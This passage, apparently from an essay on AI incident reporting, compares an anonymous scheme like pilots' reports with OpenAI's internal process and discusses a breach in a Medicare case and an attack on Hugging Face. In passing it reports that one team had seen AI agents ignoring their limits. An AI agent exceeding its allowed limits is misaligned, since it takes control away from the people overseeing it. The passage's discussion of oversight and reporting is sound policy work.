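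A similar scheme for AI would probably not have shortened the first 54 days of the Medicare case, since there is no sign anyone at OpenAI had noticed the breach. It might have helped more before the attack on Hugging Face, when one team had already seen agents ignoring their limits. OpenAI now lets any employee flag an incident, but its own teams investigate and decide whether to publish, which is a conflict of interest. An outside body could remove that conflict but would struggle to keep reports anonymous. Pilots' reports are harder to trace because thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but so few companies build frontier models that a description of the test might identify the company.
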